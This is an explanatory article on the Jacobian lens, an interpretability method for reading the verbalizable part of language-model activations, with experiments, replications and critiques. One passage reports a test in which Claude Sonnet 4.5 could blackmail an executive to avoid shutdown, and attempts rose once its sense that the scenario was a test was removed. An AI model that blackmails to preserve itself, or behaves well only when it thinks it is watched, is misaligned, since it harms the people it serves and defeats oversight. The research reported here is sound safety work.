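Small parts of an activation can have large effects, as another Anthropic team reported in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, gives each token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. They calculate how a small change in an activation h would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average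 the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The average matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. A representation of France might make "Paris" more likely after "the capital is" and "French" more likely after "they speak". Averaging over many texts tends to cancel the effects specific to one context and leave "France".

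For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the model's "spider" component with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

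To find out whether the lens had isolated the part that matters, they obtained vectors for whole concepts by other methods and split each one into a combination of lens directions, the *sayable part*, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately. In one experiment the model chose an item, such as a sport, and named it, and a swap succeeded if it put the new item among the five likeliest answers. In another, the swap had to make the new answer to a two-step question the likeliest:

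| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens direction for the word | 88% | 60% |
| The sayable part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the sayable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The sayable part made up only 6–7% of a typical concept vector in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the other. Most of the effect of the rest of the vector disappeared when the sayable part could not change, so it had worked mainly by changing the sayable part in later layers.

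The team also used the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Part of the model's good behaviour had therefore depended on recognising the test.

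### Replications and doubts

The paper's title refers to a theory that a human thought is conscious if a shared "workspace" makes it available to many mental processes at once. The team takes no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

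In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he and his colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, works through a smaller reproduction on an open model. Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to it. But he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and he would use it to generate hypotheses. He also doubts that all the finer details will hold in other models.

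Patrick Butlin and three fellow researchers question whether the sayable part is a single system. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next stage of processing amplifies the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and took this as evidence that many parts of the network read them. Butlin and his co-authors point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later words, and that these directions could exert their influence through unrelated mechanisms. This objection weakens the claim that the concepts share one workspace, but it doesn't affect the swap results, which show what individual concepts do.

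Counting the concepts is also difficult. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, whereas the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, put human working memory at three or four items, but the directions overlap in meaning. After the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few words of a long list of animals, it showed nearly all the animals on the list, including those the model hadn't read yet. In lists of unrelated words, it showed only about six of the words read so far. An auditor who sees "whale" in a readout therefore can't conclude that the model is representing a whale, because the word may be part of how the model represents sea animals in general.

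### What the rest of the activation does

The lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, after correcting for what random directions would explain. The remaining variation also affects what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

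In another task, the model had to continue a text with lines of equal width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. During this task, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The information was available all along, but the model converted it into a reportable form only when the task required this.

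Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, also affected some tasks much more than others. When applied to enough layers, it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely lowered it on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a review was positive. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

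So words may be able to describe the rest of an activation too. A describer with a score of 0.7 must convey much more than the sayable tenth, though the comparison is rough because the two teams studied mostly different models and measured variation differently. For example, the describer could mention a line's width even when the target isn't ready to report it. But such a description still misses 30% of the variation, which is more than the whole sayable part, so a high score doesn't show that the description includes the concepts the model uses to reason.

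The lens has the opposite weakness. It picks out those concepts, but only as separate tokens. It shows "prompt" and "injection" without indicating that they belong together, and "spider", "legs" and "eight" without the relation between them. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that if training has turned a misaligned behaviour into a habit, a model might carry it out as automatically as it breaks lines, without the relevant words appearing in the lens.
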